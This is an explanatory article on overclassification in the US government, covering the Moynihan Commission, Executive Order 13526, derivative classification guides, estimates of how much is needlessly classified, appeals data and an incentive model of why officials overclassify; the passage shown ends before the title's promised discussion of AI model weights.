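# Overclassification and the protection of government secrets, with the case of AI research and model weights

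## How the United States classifies information

Classification is the formal marking of government information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The marking restricts who may see the information and governs how people store, send and eventually release it. Overclassification means marking information that needs no protection, setting the level too high, or leaving the marking in place too long. A familiar complaint is that overclassification keeps the public from seeing what its government does. A less obvious one is that it makes secrets harder to protect. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, "Secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall."

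Releasing the minutes of an old trade negotiation can help protect the name of a spy only if both secrets draw on the same limited resources, such as money for safes and guards, investigators to vet staff, or the patience of the people who handle the papers. Whether they do depends on how the classification system works.

### The Commission

Congress created the Commission in a 1994 law on the State Department's budget and powers (Public Law 103-236). Congress directed it to investigate "all matters in any way related to" the laws, orders, regulations and practices on classified information and security clearances, and to make recommendations.

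The President appointed four of the twelve members, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader appointed two each. Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, was chairman, and Representative Larry Combest, a Texas Republican, was vice chairman. The other members were Senator Jesse Helms, Representative Lee Hamilton, the former Director of Central Intelligence John Deutch, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, John Podesta, Martin Faga, Alison Fortier, Richard Fox, Ellen Hume and Maurice Sonnenberg. The commission issued a unanimous report on 3 March 1997. In their covering letter, Moynihan and Combest noted that it was the first statutory inquiry into government secrecy in 40 years and only the second ever. The first, the Commission on Government Security, reported in 1957.

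Moynihan and Helms agreed on the report, and a former intelligence chief took part, so it is hard to dismiss as advocacy by one party or by outsiders. It is still the judgement of twelve people, and their statement about protecting secrets is a causal claim that needs its own evidence.

### Rules that a president can rewrite

The Commission found that classification, outside nuclear matters, has never had a basis in statute. Presidents set the rules by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that a later president can replace by signing a new one. The Commission wanted Congress to put the principles of classification into law.

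President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current classification rules. It replaced an order that President Clinton had issued in 1995. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees classification across the executive branch. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, is the latest confirmation that Executive Order 13526 defines the rules. It accompanied guidance that he signed on 17 August 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes structural reform as something the advisory board was still evaluating, and it mentions no new order.

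### The first decision

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials with written delegated authority may make this decision. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, puts the number of these officials at under 5,400 in 1995, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s.

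Under Obama's order, such an official may classify information only if all of the following hold:

- The official has original classification authority.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government. A company's research on its own account therefore lies outside the order unless the government gains control of it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories. They include weapons systems and military operations, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
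- The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage also determines the level of classification. Information is Confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "damage", Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". The order defines damage to national security as harm to the country's defence or foreign relations, but does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave". Two careful officials can therefore read the same page and choose different levels, as the Moynihan Commission acknowledged. At the time of the commission, 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

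Under the order, an official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, and it exempts basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

Every original classification decision must set a date or event that ends the classification. The default is ten years if the official cannot name an earlier date or event, and the official can extend this to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough. The main exceptions are the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, which can stay secret for longer.

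### Guides and copies

Most people who classify documents do so only derivatively, which means they mark new material as classified because it repeats or draws on information that is already classified. Derivative classification requires no special authority, and the Moynihan Commission estimated that some three million people in government and industry could do it. It accounted for 94 percent of all classification actions in the six years before the commission's report.

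Derivative classifiers either carry over the markings from an earlier document or follow a classification guide, which lists the secret facts about a programme and gives a classification level and duration for each. When Obama signed his order, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) said more than two thousand guides were in use and described them as the system's detailed operating instructions. In 1997, many guides were hundreds of pages long, many were themselves classified, and some contradicted one another.

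The quality of classification guides matters because a fault in a guide passes into every document that someone marks from it. Inspectors for ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reviewed nine guides line by line from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found all but one deficient in some respect. Two guides lacked a signature or did not properly name the responsible authority, and two failed to give a classification level for each item. In three, the reasons were missing or the wording was so weak that staff who were supposed to follow a classification decision had to make one themselves. These are elementary faults, though nine guides from three agencies are too few to support a rate for the whole government.

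The rules for derivative classifiers have tightened since 1997. The Commission complained that most of them had little or no formal training and that nobody could trace a marking back to the person who applied it. Obama's order requires derivative classifiers to identify themselves on each document and to take training that emphasizes avoiding overclassification at least every two years.

### Who may read a secret

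A person must meet three conditions to read classified information. They need a security clearance, which means that an agency has investigated them and found that it can trust them with classified information up to a given level. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need-to-know, which Obama's order defines as a determination that someone requires specific classified information for a lawful and authorised government function. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not give someone access to everything marked Top Secret.

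Whether agencies followed the need-to-know principle closely had been in dispute for decades when the Moynihan Commission wrote its report, and computer networks were making the principle harder to enforce. The Commission gave the example of Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal version of the internet, where cleared staff could open material they might not need for their work.

Officials who do not trust the ordinary rules to protect a particular secret can add a compartment, which restricts access to a named list of cleared people. The order's general term for this is "special access program". Only a few senior officials may create one, usually after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules are not enough. In 1997 the Defense Department had about 150 of these programs, down from 200 in the late 1980s, and the intelligence agencies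 had roughly 300 compartments, down from an estimated 800. Neither figure includes compartments within other compartments.

### One fact, ten documents

In a hypothetical case, a naval radar called Heron cannot detect anything flying below 40 metres. An official with original classification authority reasons that an enemy who knew this would fly missiles at 30 metres. She can describe the damage and judges it serious, so she classifies the figure as Secret. She expects the Navy to retire Heron within a decade, so she sets a declassification date in 2036. Her staff then add the minimum detection height to the Heron classification guide, with its Secret level and 2036 declassification date.

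Over the following year, ten people write documents that contain the figure, including a repair manual, a budget request, a comparison with a foreign radar, and an email asking whether 40 metres is right. None of them has original authority or decides whether the figure deserves secrecy. They take the marking from the guide or copy it from another document. The radar comparison also draws on an intelligence report due to be declassified in 2051. Since a derivative classifier must carry forward the longest period among the sources, the comparison stays classified until 2051.

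If each of the ten documents goes to twenty people and nobody receives two, one official's judgement means that two hundred readers need a clearance, a signed agreement and a need-to-know. The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* lists the work that follows from such a judgement. Agencies must pay to protect the information for as long as it stays classified, and they must investigate the people who use it. Staff may have to remove the secret from a document before they can share the rest more widely, and someone must review the document before its release.

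If the official was wrong, perhaps because any engineer could work out the limit from a photograph of the antenna, the error is now in eleven places, counting the guide. The order encourages readers who spot the error to challenge it formally, and forbids retribution against them. The markings stand until someone with the authority changes the decision, even if a newspaper prints the figure, because a leak does not automatically declassify information.

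Ten copies may be a modest assumption. The Commission's percentages imply nearly sixteen derivative actions for every original one.

### Nuclear information

Congress wrote separate rules after the Second World War to protect information about nuclear weapons and materials. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

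Information that fits the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without anyone having to decide that it is secret, so people in the field call it "born classified". If Heron's 40 metres had been a dimension of a warhead, the first step in the example would have been unnecessary, because the engineer would have created a secret by working out the number. No official would have described the damage from disclosure, and the number would have had no default release date. According to the Moynihan Commission, Energy Department officials attributed 80 to 90 percent of the department's classification decisions to the Act.

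Restricted Data has the same three levels as other classified information, but only the Energy Department can declassify it. With the Defense Department's agreement, the Energy Department can move information that mainly concerns the military use of atomic weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information remains classified, and agencies handle it much like ordinary secrets. Obama's order does not change these rules.

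### Three pillars

The Commission described the protection of secrets as resting on three pillars. First, officials identify what must stay secret and secure it physically. Second, they use clearances and need-to-know to share it only with people they have reason to trust. Third, they punish those who break the rules, under the espionage laws or by administrative measures such as dismissal. In the Heron example, the first pillar is the guide and the safe, the second is the vetting of two hundred readers, and the third is any penalty for the reader who talks to a reporter.

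The Commission added that weakness in one pillar may lead officials to overextend the others. If they believe that leakers go unpunished, they may vet staff more strictly and classify more. This was an observation about how administrators behave, and the Commission gave no figures for it. If the Commission is right, part of the growth in secrecy is a response to leaks and has little to do with how sensitive the information is. That response is reasonable as long as extra classification makes secrets safer, an assumption the Commission rejected.

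## What overclassification is and how much of it there is

The Commission's argument that less secrecy would mean better protection is stronger if a large share of classified material needs no protection, since cutting a small share would change little. Nobody has measured that share properly. Estimates from officials and investigators range from about 1 percent of classified documents to about 90 percent, and much of the gap comes from disagreement about what to count.

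### Three ways to classify too much

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, described the same three kinds of overclassification to a Senate committee (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023): classifying information needlessly, at too high a level, or for too long. One of her examples of needless classification is a Navy report from the Second World War called "Shark Attacks on Human Beings". Of the 69 attacks it described, 55 had happened between 1907 and 1940, and newspapers had covered at least five of the others. It also contained an article from a 1916 museum magazine. The report stayed classified until 1958, when a House subcommittee asked whether the classification was justified.

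Classification at too high a level is harder to catch, because the information may well need some protection. For years the intelligence agencies kept images from their electro-optical systems in a tightly restricted compartment. From 1995, according to the Moynihan Commission, they issued an estimated 95 percent of them at the Secret level so that military users, few of whom held a higher clearance, could see them. The old restriction may always have been tighter than necessary, or the images may have become less sensitive after the Cold War.

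Goitein's example of secrets kept too long is the total intelligence budget. The CIA disclosed the totals for 1997 and 1998, then insisted that totals going back to 1947 had to stay secret. It is hard to see how disclosing the 1947 figure could do more damage than disclosing the 1998 figure. Backlogs can also keep material secret without anyone deciding that it should be. *Modernizing the Government's Classification System* (2023), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of the hearing where Goitein testified, includes an example from Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that requests government records. He had asked for papers on a meeting between President George W. Bush and outside experts, none of whom had clearances. The Bush library found 1,600 classified pages and told him they would take 12 years just to reach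 the queue for declassification.

### Secrecy of other kinds

Classifying information that needs protection is not overclassification as defined here, even if keeping it secret is unwise. Suppose Congress is about to vote on buying more of the hypothetical Heron radars, which cannot detect anything below 40 metres. An enemy could use the 40-metre figure, so it meets every condition for Secret. Keeping it secret may still be unwise, because the public will not learn of the flaw before the vote.

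That boundary depends on the standard for classification. President Reagan's order said that officials "shall" classify information that met the test, while Clinton's 1995 order said only that they "may". The Moynihan Commission wanted officials also to weigh the cost of protecting the information, the real threat to it and the public's interest in knowing. Someone who applied that test to Heron might well decide that the figure should be public.

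If the official instead classifies the figure because a defective radar would embarrass the Navy, that is concealment, which the current order forbids. Goitein lists real cases of concealment alongside the shark report. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, instructed staff to mark as Secret any document on radiation experiments with people that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In the 1960s officials classified the FBI's wiretapping of Martin Luther King as Top Secret, although the FBI's own stated aim was to discredit him. Grouping these cases with the shark report is reasonable when asking whether overclassification weakens secrecy, since both kinds involve classifying material that no enemy could use. But better training might have kept the shark report from being classified, while it would do little to stop an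 official who knows the rule and means to evade it.

Agencies put markings such as "For Official Use Only" on unclassified information that they still want to restrict, and readers need no clearance to see it. The Moynihan Commission surveyed departments and agencies and found at least 52 such markings, about 40 of them used by bodies that also classify information. Almost any employee could apply one. The markings contribute to overclassification, although they fall outside its definition. Some staff mistook them for a fourth level of classification and handled the papers as if they were classified. Some officials admitted improperly classifying information because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise.

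A 2010 executive order was meant to replace this patchwork with a single programme, Controlled Unclassified Information. At the end of fiscal 2024, ISOO found that only half of the 82 departments and agencies it tracked had finished writing their policies for it.

### One name, one word

The Moynihan Commission found an intelligence agency's memo to its employees about a "family day", when relatives could visit. The agency had classified it Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Another intelligence agency classified the entire agenda of a meeting with the Commission because one word, which was not important to the topic, revealed a classified relationship.

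Each of these pages contained something that deserved protection, even though classifying them looks needless. The memo revealed that a named person, supposedly employed elsewhere, worked for an intelligence agency, so the official who marked it Confidential was following the rules. But the memo didn't need the name, and the agency could have left it off and sent the memo out unclassified.

Whether the memo counts as overclassified depends on whether we count documents or pieces of information. The memo and the agenda each contain a real secret, so both are properly classified as documents, even though nearly all the information in them is harmless. The usual remedy is portion marking, in which the author labels each part of a document with its own classification level. This helps later readers pull out the harmless parts, but the whole document still has to be kept in a safe.

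Individual portion markings can also be wrong. Goitein cites a 2006 cable in which an American diplomat described a wedding he had attended in Dagestan, in southern Russia. One paragraph, itself marked Confidential, explained which family holds a reception on which day of a typical three-day wedding. In a student's paper on espionage, the Air Force's investigative office marked a page Secret although it contained only a quotation from a spy novel.

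The Commission also found that agencies had classified information about the logistics and administrative support of weapons systems, although it was doubtful that disclosure could do any harm. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, some officials answered "I'm not sure", and others said this was just how they prepared their materials. These answers suggest that nobody had checked whether the slides needed protection, although some may have.

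None of this shows how often officials overclassify. They make millions of markings a year, so someone looking for absurd examples would find plenty even if 99 percent were correct.

### Estimates from 1 percent to 90 percent

ISOO produced the lowest figures, and they are the only ones clearly based on reading a large number of documents. Its director, Steven Garfinkel, told a House hearing in 1982 that about 5 percent of the documents his office reviewed clearly did not merit classification. In its report for fiscal 1992, the office said it had reviewed nearly 11,000 documents. It judged that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and that another 1.7 percent were questionable, about 350 documents in all. In May 1996 Garfinkel told the Commission's staff that the problem was between 5 and 10 percent "at most". His office had not inspected any agency's classified documents on site since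 1994, so this last figure looks more like experienced judgement than a fresh count. The Commission summed up ISOO's position as 1 to 10 percent.

In 1995 the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reached a similar conclusion but gave no figure. The inspector general found the department's classification process "fundamentally sound" and said needless classification did not explain the size of its classified holdings. This matters because the Defense Department and the CIA together accounted for over 80 percent of all classification. But in 1985 a commission under General Richard Stilwell, which the Defense Secretary set up after Navy members were arrested for espionage, had concluded that too much of the department's information appeared to be classified.

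The high estimates are a mixed lot:

- In 1970 a Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz reported that the department could profitably cut classified scientific and technical information "by perhaps as much as 90 percent". This was an upper limit, and it left out everything that was not scientific or technical.
- In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees proposed a new classification system under which roughly nine-tenths of what was then classified would no longer qualify.
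- Rodney McDaniel, who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council under Reagan, estimated that only 10 percent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets". The Commission took the remark from a 1991 book on military command and control.
- In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official responsible for counterintelligence and security, told a House subcommittee that overclassification stood at about 50 percent.

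At the 2023 Senate hearing the chairman, Gary Peters, said experts inside and outside government estimated that between 50 and 90 percent of classified material could safely be public. Goitein repeated the range and attributed it to insiders. Neither explained how anyone had arrived at it. It probably comes from the estimates in her written statement, which are Haave's 50 percent, the Seitz task force's 90 percent, and McDaniel's view that 10 percent of classification was legitimate. If so, the range rests on a few informed opinions given over more than thirty years, one of them about science alone. These opinions should be taken seriously because they came from people who knew the system well, but it would be wrong to quote the range as though someone had drawn a sample.

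Agencies reported a little over 3.5 million classification actions for 1995, a figure the Commission called an "extremely rough estimate". Between 35,000 and 350,000 of these were unnecessary by ISOO's estimate of 1 to 10 percent, and 3.15 million by McDaniel's estimate of 90 percent. The highest total is ninety times the lowest. An action means marking one document, which might be a one-page memo or several hundred pages long, so the count doesn't measure how much paper was involved.

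Given all this, the Commission thought that trying to measure overclassification precisely might be futile and would do little to explain its causes. It may be right about the causes, but its central claim depends on roughly how much overclassification there is. Clearing out 90 percent of the safes would change the whole system, while clearing out 1 percent would free very little guarding, vetting or attention for the secrets that matter.

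### Obeying the rules and needing the secret

The estimates conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. ISOO's reviewers and the inspector general mainly checked how well agencies applied the existing system. The House staff's nine-tenths is the share that would no longer qualify for classification if Congress adopted their proposal. That figure could be right even if only 1.5 percent of markings break the current rules.

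This is especially easy when the rules are broad. For instance, any information about foreign relations was eligible for classification. The order also required officials to decide whether disclosure would cause damage, but the Commission found that they often classified everything in an eligible category without making that separate decision. A reviewer who also treats eligibility as enough will find few mistakes.

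If a photograph of the antenna gives away the limit stated in the ten Heron documents, an auditor and an engineer can both do their jobs properly and reach opposite conclusions. The auditor compares each document with the classification guide, which lists the limit as Secret, and records no errors. The engineer, asked whether the limit needs protecting, says no for all ten.

Compliance figures can also mislead in the other direction. In fiscal 2024 ISOO inspectors examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. That is not a rate of overclassification. The most common fault was that a marking cited "multiple sources" but the list of sources wasn't attached, and a document with that fault can still contain a vital secret. Some documents had the wrong duration, but that can mean their secrecy would end too early as well as too late.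 The inspectors also check whether documents are over- or underclassified, but ISOO published no separate figure for that.

### The yearly counts

For decades ISOO published a government-wide count of classification decisions. Aftergood (2006) pointed out in *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* that these counts cannot show what fraction of the decisions was illegitimate, but they are still the usual evidence for claims that secrecy is growing or shrinking. Two news posts for librarians, infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* and Price's *National Archives* (2017), relayed the counts for 2015 and 2016.

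| Fiscal year | Original decisions | All decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | over 3.5 million | Moynihan Commission |
| 2001 | 260,678 | 33.0 million | ISOO |
| 2005 | 258,633 | 14.2 million | FAS, Aftergood |
| 2015 | 53,425 | 52.8 million | infoDOCKET |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million | Price |
| 2017 | over 50,000 | about 50 million | Goitein |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Original decisions, which create new secrets, fell by about four-fifths between 2005 and 2017. Much of the fall came in 2012, when they dropped by 42 percent, and Aftergood (2014) reported a further drop of 20 percent in 2013. The decline may reflect real restraint, but it may also reflect fuller classification guides, since an official who finds an item already in a guide doesn't need to make a new decision. Some agencies gave the Moynihan Commission that explanation for earlier declines.

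The totals are much less trustworthy. In 2006 Aftergood described the 15.6 million decisions of fiscal 2004 as a record high, but ISOO had reported more than twice as many for 2001, so the two figures cannot belong to one consistent series. From fiscal 2009, ISOO asked agencies to estimate everything they classified electronically, including emails, so some of the rise from 14 million to over 50 million must come from counting more kinds of things. In fiscal 2024, inspectors found that most of the hundreds of classified documents one agency had reported creating were email replies and forwards. The increase from 3.5 million in 1995 to 50 million in 2017 therefore doesn't show that secrecy grew fourteenfold, because the two totals count different things.

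The numbers are unreliable even within a single year. In 2016 the State Department's inspector general found that the department had not validated its estimates and had left out documents created in the Secretary of State's own office. William Cira, then ISOO's acting director, told FAS that he was not especially troubled. He said an actual count was "not feasible", so agencies extrapolated from samples, and almost none of them had a trained statistician. He argued that rough trends would still be visible because agencies had used the same method for a long time. That is plausible for original decisions, but for the totals it is hard to reconcile with the 2009 change.

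ISOO no longer publishes the count, and the last public figures are for fiscal 2017. In ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, the director, Mark Bradley, wrote that after his office analysed the data, he dropped the statistical summaries because it needed more uniform and accurate ways of collecting them. *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, noted that the report had shrunk from 69 pages to 12. The reform of data collection was supposed to take several years. The annual report for fiscal 2024 gives the number of officials with original classification authority, 1,661, but not the number of decisions they made. Some counting continues out of public view, because agencies still tell inspectors how many documents they classify derivatively, and ISOO aims to review about 1 percent of them at each agency it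 visits. When Peters told the 2023 hearing that officials create 50 million classified documents every year, the latest public count was more than five years old.

### What appeals can show

Appeals come closer than any count to testing whether information needs protection. Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses, and refuses again on internal appeal, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff, so the panel is unlikely to be biased against secrecy.

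The appeals panel overrules agencies at least in part most of the time. According to Unredacted, it decided 50 appeals in fiscal 2017, declassifying 58 percent of the documents in full and 35 percent in part, and upholding the agency completely on 7 percent. In fiscal 2024 it ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part and upholding the agency on 7. The panel also released in full a batch of documents on American involvement in Laos in 1961 that had been entirely classified.

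Those results don't show that 80 or 90 percent of classified documents are overclassified, because requesters choose the documents and have every reason to choose ones they expect to win. Most of the documents are also old. The release of a paper on Laos after six decades shows that it no longer needed to be secret, but not whether the official who classified it in 1961 was right to do so. The release rate depends on whether you count documents or pages. In fiscal 2024 the panel released 61 percent in full by documents but only 32 percent by pages, because longer documents tended to come out with some passages still secret. The sample is tiny, since the panel decided 14 appeals that year and about 1,200 were waiting. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than half of the waiting cases were there because an agency had missed a deadline. In many of those, the agency has made no decision for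 the panel to reverse.

Agencies' routine reviews of old records cover far more pages, and requesters do not choose which ones. In fiscal 2015 agencies reviewed 87 million pages of historically valuable records and declassified 42 percent. In 2017 the largest review programme declassified 55 percent. If nine-tenths of classified information needed no protection, one might expect agencies to declassify more of these old pages. But the panel often overturns these same agencies' refusals, so their rates are probably too low to show whether the nine-tenths figure is right.

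The appeals do show that agencies continue to defend secrets that other security officials, with the same access and the same rules, consider unnecessary. They also reveal faults that a reversal rate doesn't measure. In fiscal 2024 the panel heard one challenge from inside the government, brought by an authorised holder of the information at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification, so the case counts as a win for the agency, but it also gave the agency detailed instructions on which portions of the text to mark.

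## Why officials classify too much and why reforms have not stopped it

Obama's order forbids officials to classify information if they have significant doubt that it needs protection. Senator Elissa Slotkin was taught the opposite when she trained as an intelligence analyst. In January 2026 she told a public meeting of the Public Interest Declassification Board that the advice was "when in doubt overclassify", and explained, "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies." ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported the meeting.

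The official's reason for classifying concerns the consequences for her, which can differ from the consequences for the country. When they differ, honest and careful people can classify far more than the country needs.

### The classifier's choice

Suppose a clerk on the hypothetical Heron radar programme writes a memo about repainting the antennas. The memo looks harmless, but there is a small chance that it gives something away, for instance the weeks when the radars will be off. Call that chance p. If the clerk leaves the memo unclassified and it proves sensitive, she suffers a personal penalty, L, such as a reprimand or a lost promotion. If she stamps it and it was harmless, she pays a personal cost, c, for the needless stamp. A clerk who considers only her own interests will classify the memo when

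p × L > c

Strictly, the right-hand side should be (1 − p) × c, because c applies only if the stamp turns out to be unnecessary, but p is so small here that the difference does not matter.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance the memo is sensitive, p, is one in a thousand. Measured in days of the clerk's pay, her loss if she leaves a sensitive memo open, L, is 100, or nearly five months' pay, and the work of classifying it, c, is 0.01, or about five minutes. Then p × L is 0.1, ten times c, so she classifies the memo. She would leave it open only if the chance that it was sensitive fell below c ÷ L, which is one in ten thousand.

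The country has more at stake than the clerk in either choice. Suppose disclosing a sensitive memo would do damage worth 1,000 days' pay, ten times the clerk's penalty, and a needless stamp costs 5 days' pay over the memo's life, because someone must store it securely, vet its readers and review it before release, and because colleagues who could have used it never see it. At a 0.001 chance of harm, leaving the memo open carries an expected loss of 1 day's pay, while stamping it costs about 5. The country is better off leaving the memo open unless the chance of harm exceeds one in 200.

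So the clerk will classify every memo with a chance of being sensitive between one in 10,000 and one in 200, although the country would be better off if she left them all open. She does this without exaggerating the danger, because in this example she bears a tenth of the harm from disclosure but only one five-hundredth of the harm from needless classification. Her threshold for classifying a memo is therefore fifty times lower than the country's.

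If disclosure would instead do damage worth 10,000 days' pay, the country would also want the memo stamped, since 0.001 × 10,000 is 10, which is more than 5. If the damage would be worth a million days' pay, the country would want the memo protected even at a chance of one in 200,000, but the clerk, who can lose only 100 days' pay, would still leave it open at any chance below one in 10,000. The same incentives can therefore produce too much secrecy about ordinary business and too little about unlikely catastrophes.

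Federal News Network reported an ISOO estimate that the government was spending more than $18.3 billion a year on classification, and contractors another $1.5 billion. That money pays for necessary secrets as well as needless ones, but none of it comes out of the pay of the officials who classify documents. Overclassification can also do harm that doesn't appear in any budget. *Overcoming a Culture of Secrecy*, the transcript of a November 2025 panel at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, gives an example. Former Representative Jane Harman recalls a scare in Las Vegas over the poison ricin, during which the explanation of what ricin was had been classified, even though police would need that information to look for it.

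### How large the penalty and the cost are

Nobody seems to have measured L or c, so the case for the model rests on what officials report and on how closely anyone checks their markings.

Ezra Cohen, a vice chair of the declassification board and a former acting under secretary of defense for intelligence, described the training much as Slotkin did. He told the CFR panel that new intelligence staff learn informally, from their first day, that everything should be classified. They are short of time, so they mark a page Secret, bar foreigners from seeing it and send it out. He said he had done so himself. Neither Cohen nor Slotkin gave an example of someone who suffered for leaving a page unclassified. Officials' fear may be out of proportion to the risk, but it still leads them to overclassify because they act on the penalty they expect.

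Cohen's remark about time also suggests that c can be lower than five minutes' work. If deciding whether a memo needs a marking takes ten minutes and copying the usual one takes a moment, the needless stamp saves effort, so c is negative. The clerk will then stamp the memo even if she is certain it is harmless. That would fit what officials told the Moynihan Commission's staff, that they marked their slides as a matter of routine.

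The rest of c is what the clerk expects to suffer if someone catches the mistake, multiplied by the chance that someone does. In the 1990s that chance was close to zero. The Moynihan Commission found that even in the mid-1980s, when ISOO's document reviews peaked, ISOO visited each agency only about once a year, and that it had only once sent an agency a formal report on abuse of classification. Its director described the job as "overseeing agency oversight". ISOO had no power over nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act.

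The chance that an inspector will review any given classification decision is still small. ISOO's inspectors read 161 documents in fiscal 2024, or roughly one for every 300,000 classification decisions made in a year, based on the last public count. The true chance is higher because agencies also inspect themselves, and they reported to ISOO that they devote the equivalent of 649 full-time employees to this work. But an inspector who finds a needless marking usually has no reason to make trouble for the clerk who applied it, because he can't identify anyone it harmed.

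Some officials personally benefit from classifying information. The Brennan Center lists concealing information as an incentive to overclassify, along with a culture of secrecy. For an official who is hiding a scandal, the condition becomes p × L + b > c, where b is what the concealment is worth to him. He will classify a page even if he knows no enemy could use it. Better training will not stop him, but better inspection might, because he has to fear exposure as well as correction.

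Cohen thought culture was the hardest thing to change and called most of the rest "essentially mechanical". Culture and incentives are partly rival explanations. If staff classify because of what they stand to lose, they should stop soon after the penalties change, whereas a habit learned from senior colleagues could outlast the penalties by a generation, since Cohen spoke of recruits who would stay for thirty years. The best evidence comes from the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and defence staff. In the 1990s its email system would not send or print an internal message until the sender had certified whether it needed classification. Morton Halperin, a former official, told the Commission's staff that this had contributed to a recent fall in classification there. The people and their culture were the same, and the system had changed only the effort needed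 to mark a message without thinking. Halperin's account covers one small office and gives no figures, but it favours the incentive explanation.

### Copying from poor guides

The clerk with the repainting memo judges it for herself, but most people who mark documents don't have to, because they classify derivatively. If the classification guide lists an item as Secret, a clerk is safe following it. Her own estimate of p hardly matters, because she alone takes the blame if she departs from the guide and turns out to be wrong.

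The outcome then depends on whoever wrote the guide, and that official's incentives are worse than the clerk's. Adding a line to a guide takes him the same five minutes, but the country pays for every document that repeats it. At the Moynihan Commission's ratio of nearly sixteen derivative actions to one original, and 5 days' pay per document, a needless line costs the country about 80 days' pay. The Commission also wrote that original classifiers had more influence than their small share of classification actions suggested. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had already warned in 1979 that guides let thousands of people classify without being personally accountable.

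Classification guides also go out of date. In 1997 some agencies did not revise theirs regularly. This particularly concerned contractors, who had to follow the guides even though agencies often wrote them without consulting them. Some guides took no account of information that was already public, so a contractor's engineer might have to mark a figure as classified despite knowing that it had appeared in a trade magazine.

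ISOO's inspectors found faults in eight of the nine guides they read in fiscal 2024. Three gave weak reasons for classifying or left the decision to the reader, who has every incentive to classify. One did not properly specify when the secrecy should end. Another agency's guide met the requirements, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed there used it or knew that it existed. At the CFR panel, Cohen said that officials also apply the reasons listed in guides to information they don't cover, and that nobody can check. He gave no count of such cases, so it is unclear how common they are.

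Training is the usual remedy, and the Commission blamed the lack of it for much careless marking. In the model, training improves the clerk's estimate of p, the chance of harm. If she thinks it is one in a hundred when it is one in a thousand, training can correct her, but she will still stamp the memo because her threshold is one in ten thousand. Good training will therefore help people who don't know the rules much more than people who know them and are protecting themselves.

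Agencies don't always enforce their classification training. ISOO looked at training materials from the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce and the Interior, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Agency for International Development. Only one of the five cut off access to classified systems for staff who had missed their training. Four could not prove that all their original classifiers had taken the annual course. One agency's course for derivative classifiers omitted some of the required material on what may not be classified, which is the part most relevant to overclassification.

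### Fewer people with original authority

Reformers have long blamed overclassification on the number of officials who can make original classification decisions. Many officials held this authority because colleagues saw it as a mark of status. Almost 60,000 people held it in the early 1970s, and agencies had cut that number by about 97 percent by fiscal 2024.

This reform changed none of the three terms in the model. It reduced the number of people with the authority to create a new secret, but those who kept that authority had the same reasons to use it, and the three million derivative classifiers had never needed it. Under the model, the number of original decisions should fall, with no clear change in the total number of classification decisions.

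The counts suggest that this is roughly what happened. Original decisions fell, although fuller guides may explain part of the decline. In 1995 the total was the lowest since ISOO began counting in 1979, which supports the reformers, but the Cold War had also just ended. The total then rose. The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Too Secret* (2011), a radio programme with the former ISOO director William Leonard as its guest, reported that officials had classified nearly 77 million documents in the previous year, 40 percent more than in the year before. Some of the rise may come from agencies getting better at counting electronic documents, but the counting error would have to be very large for the reform to have succeeded.

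Many officials who still hold original classification authority don't use it. In fiscal 2024 ISOO found one agency where several of these officials had not classified or declassified anything in over a decade, and another where four had not done so in nearly 15 years. It concluded that many of the people who hold the authority don't need it. Taking it from them would not reduce the number of secrets, because they aren't creating any. If many of the 60,000 officials who held it in the early 1970s weren't using it either, the cut in their number reduced classification less than it appears to have.

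### Levels, categories and the wording of the test

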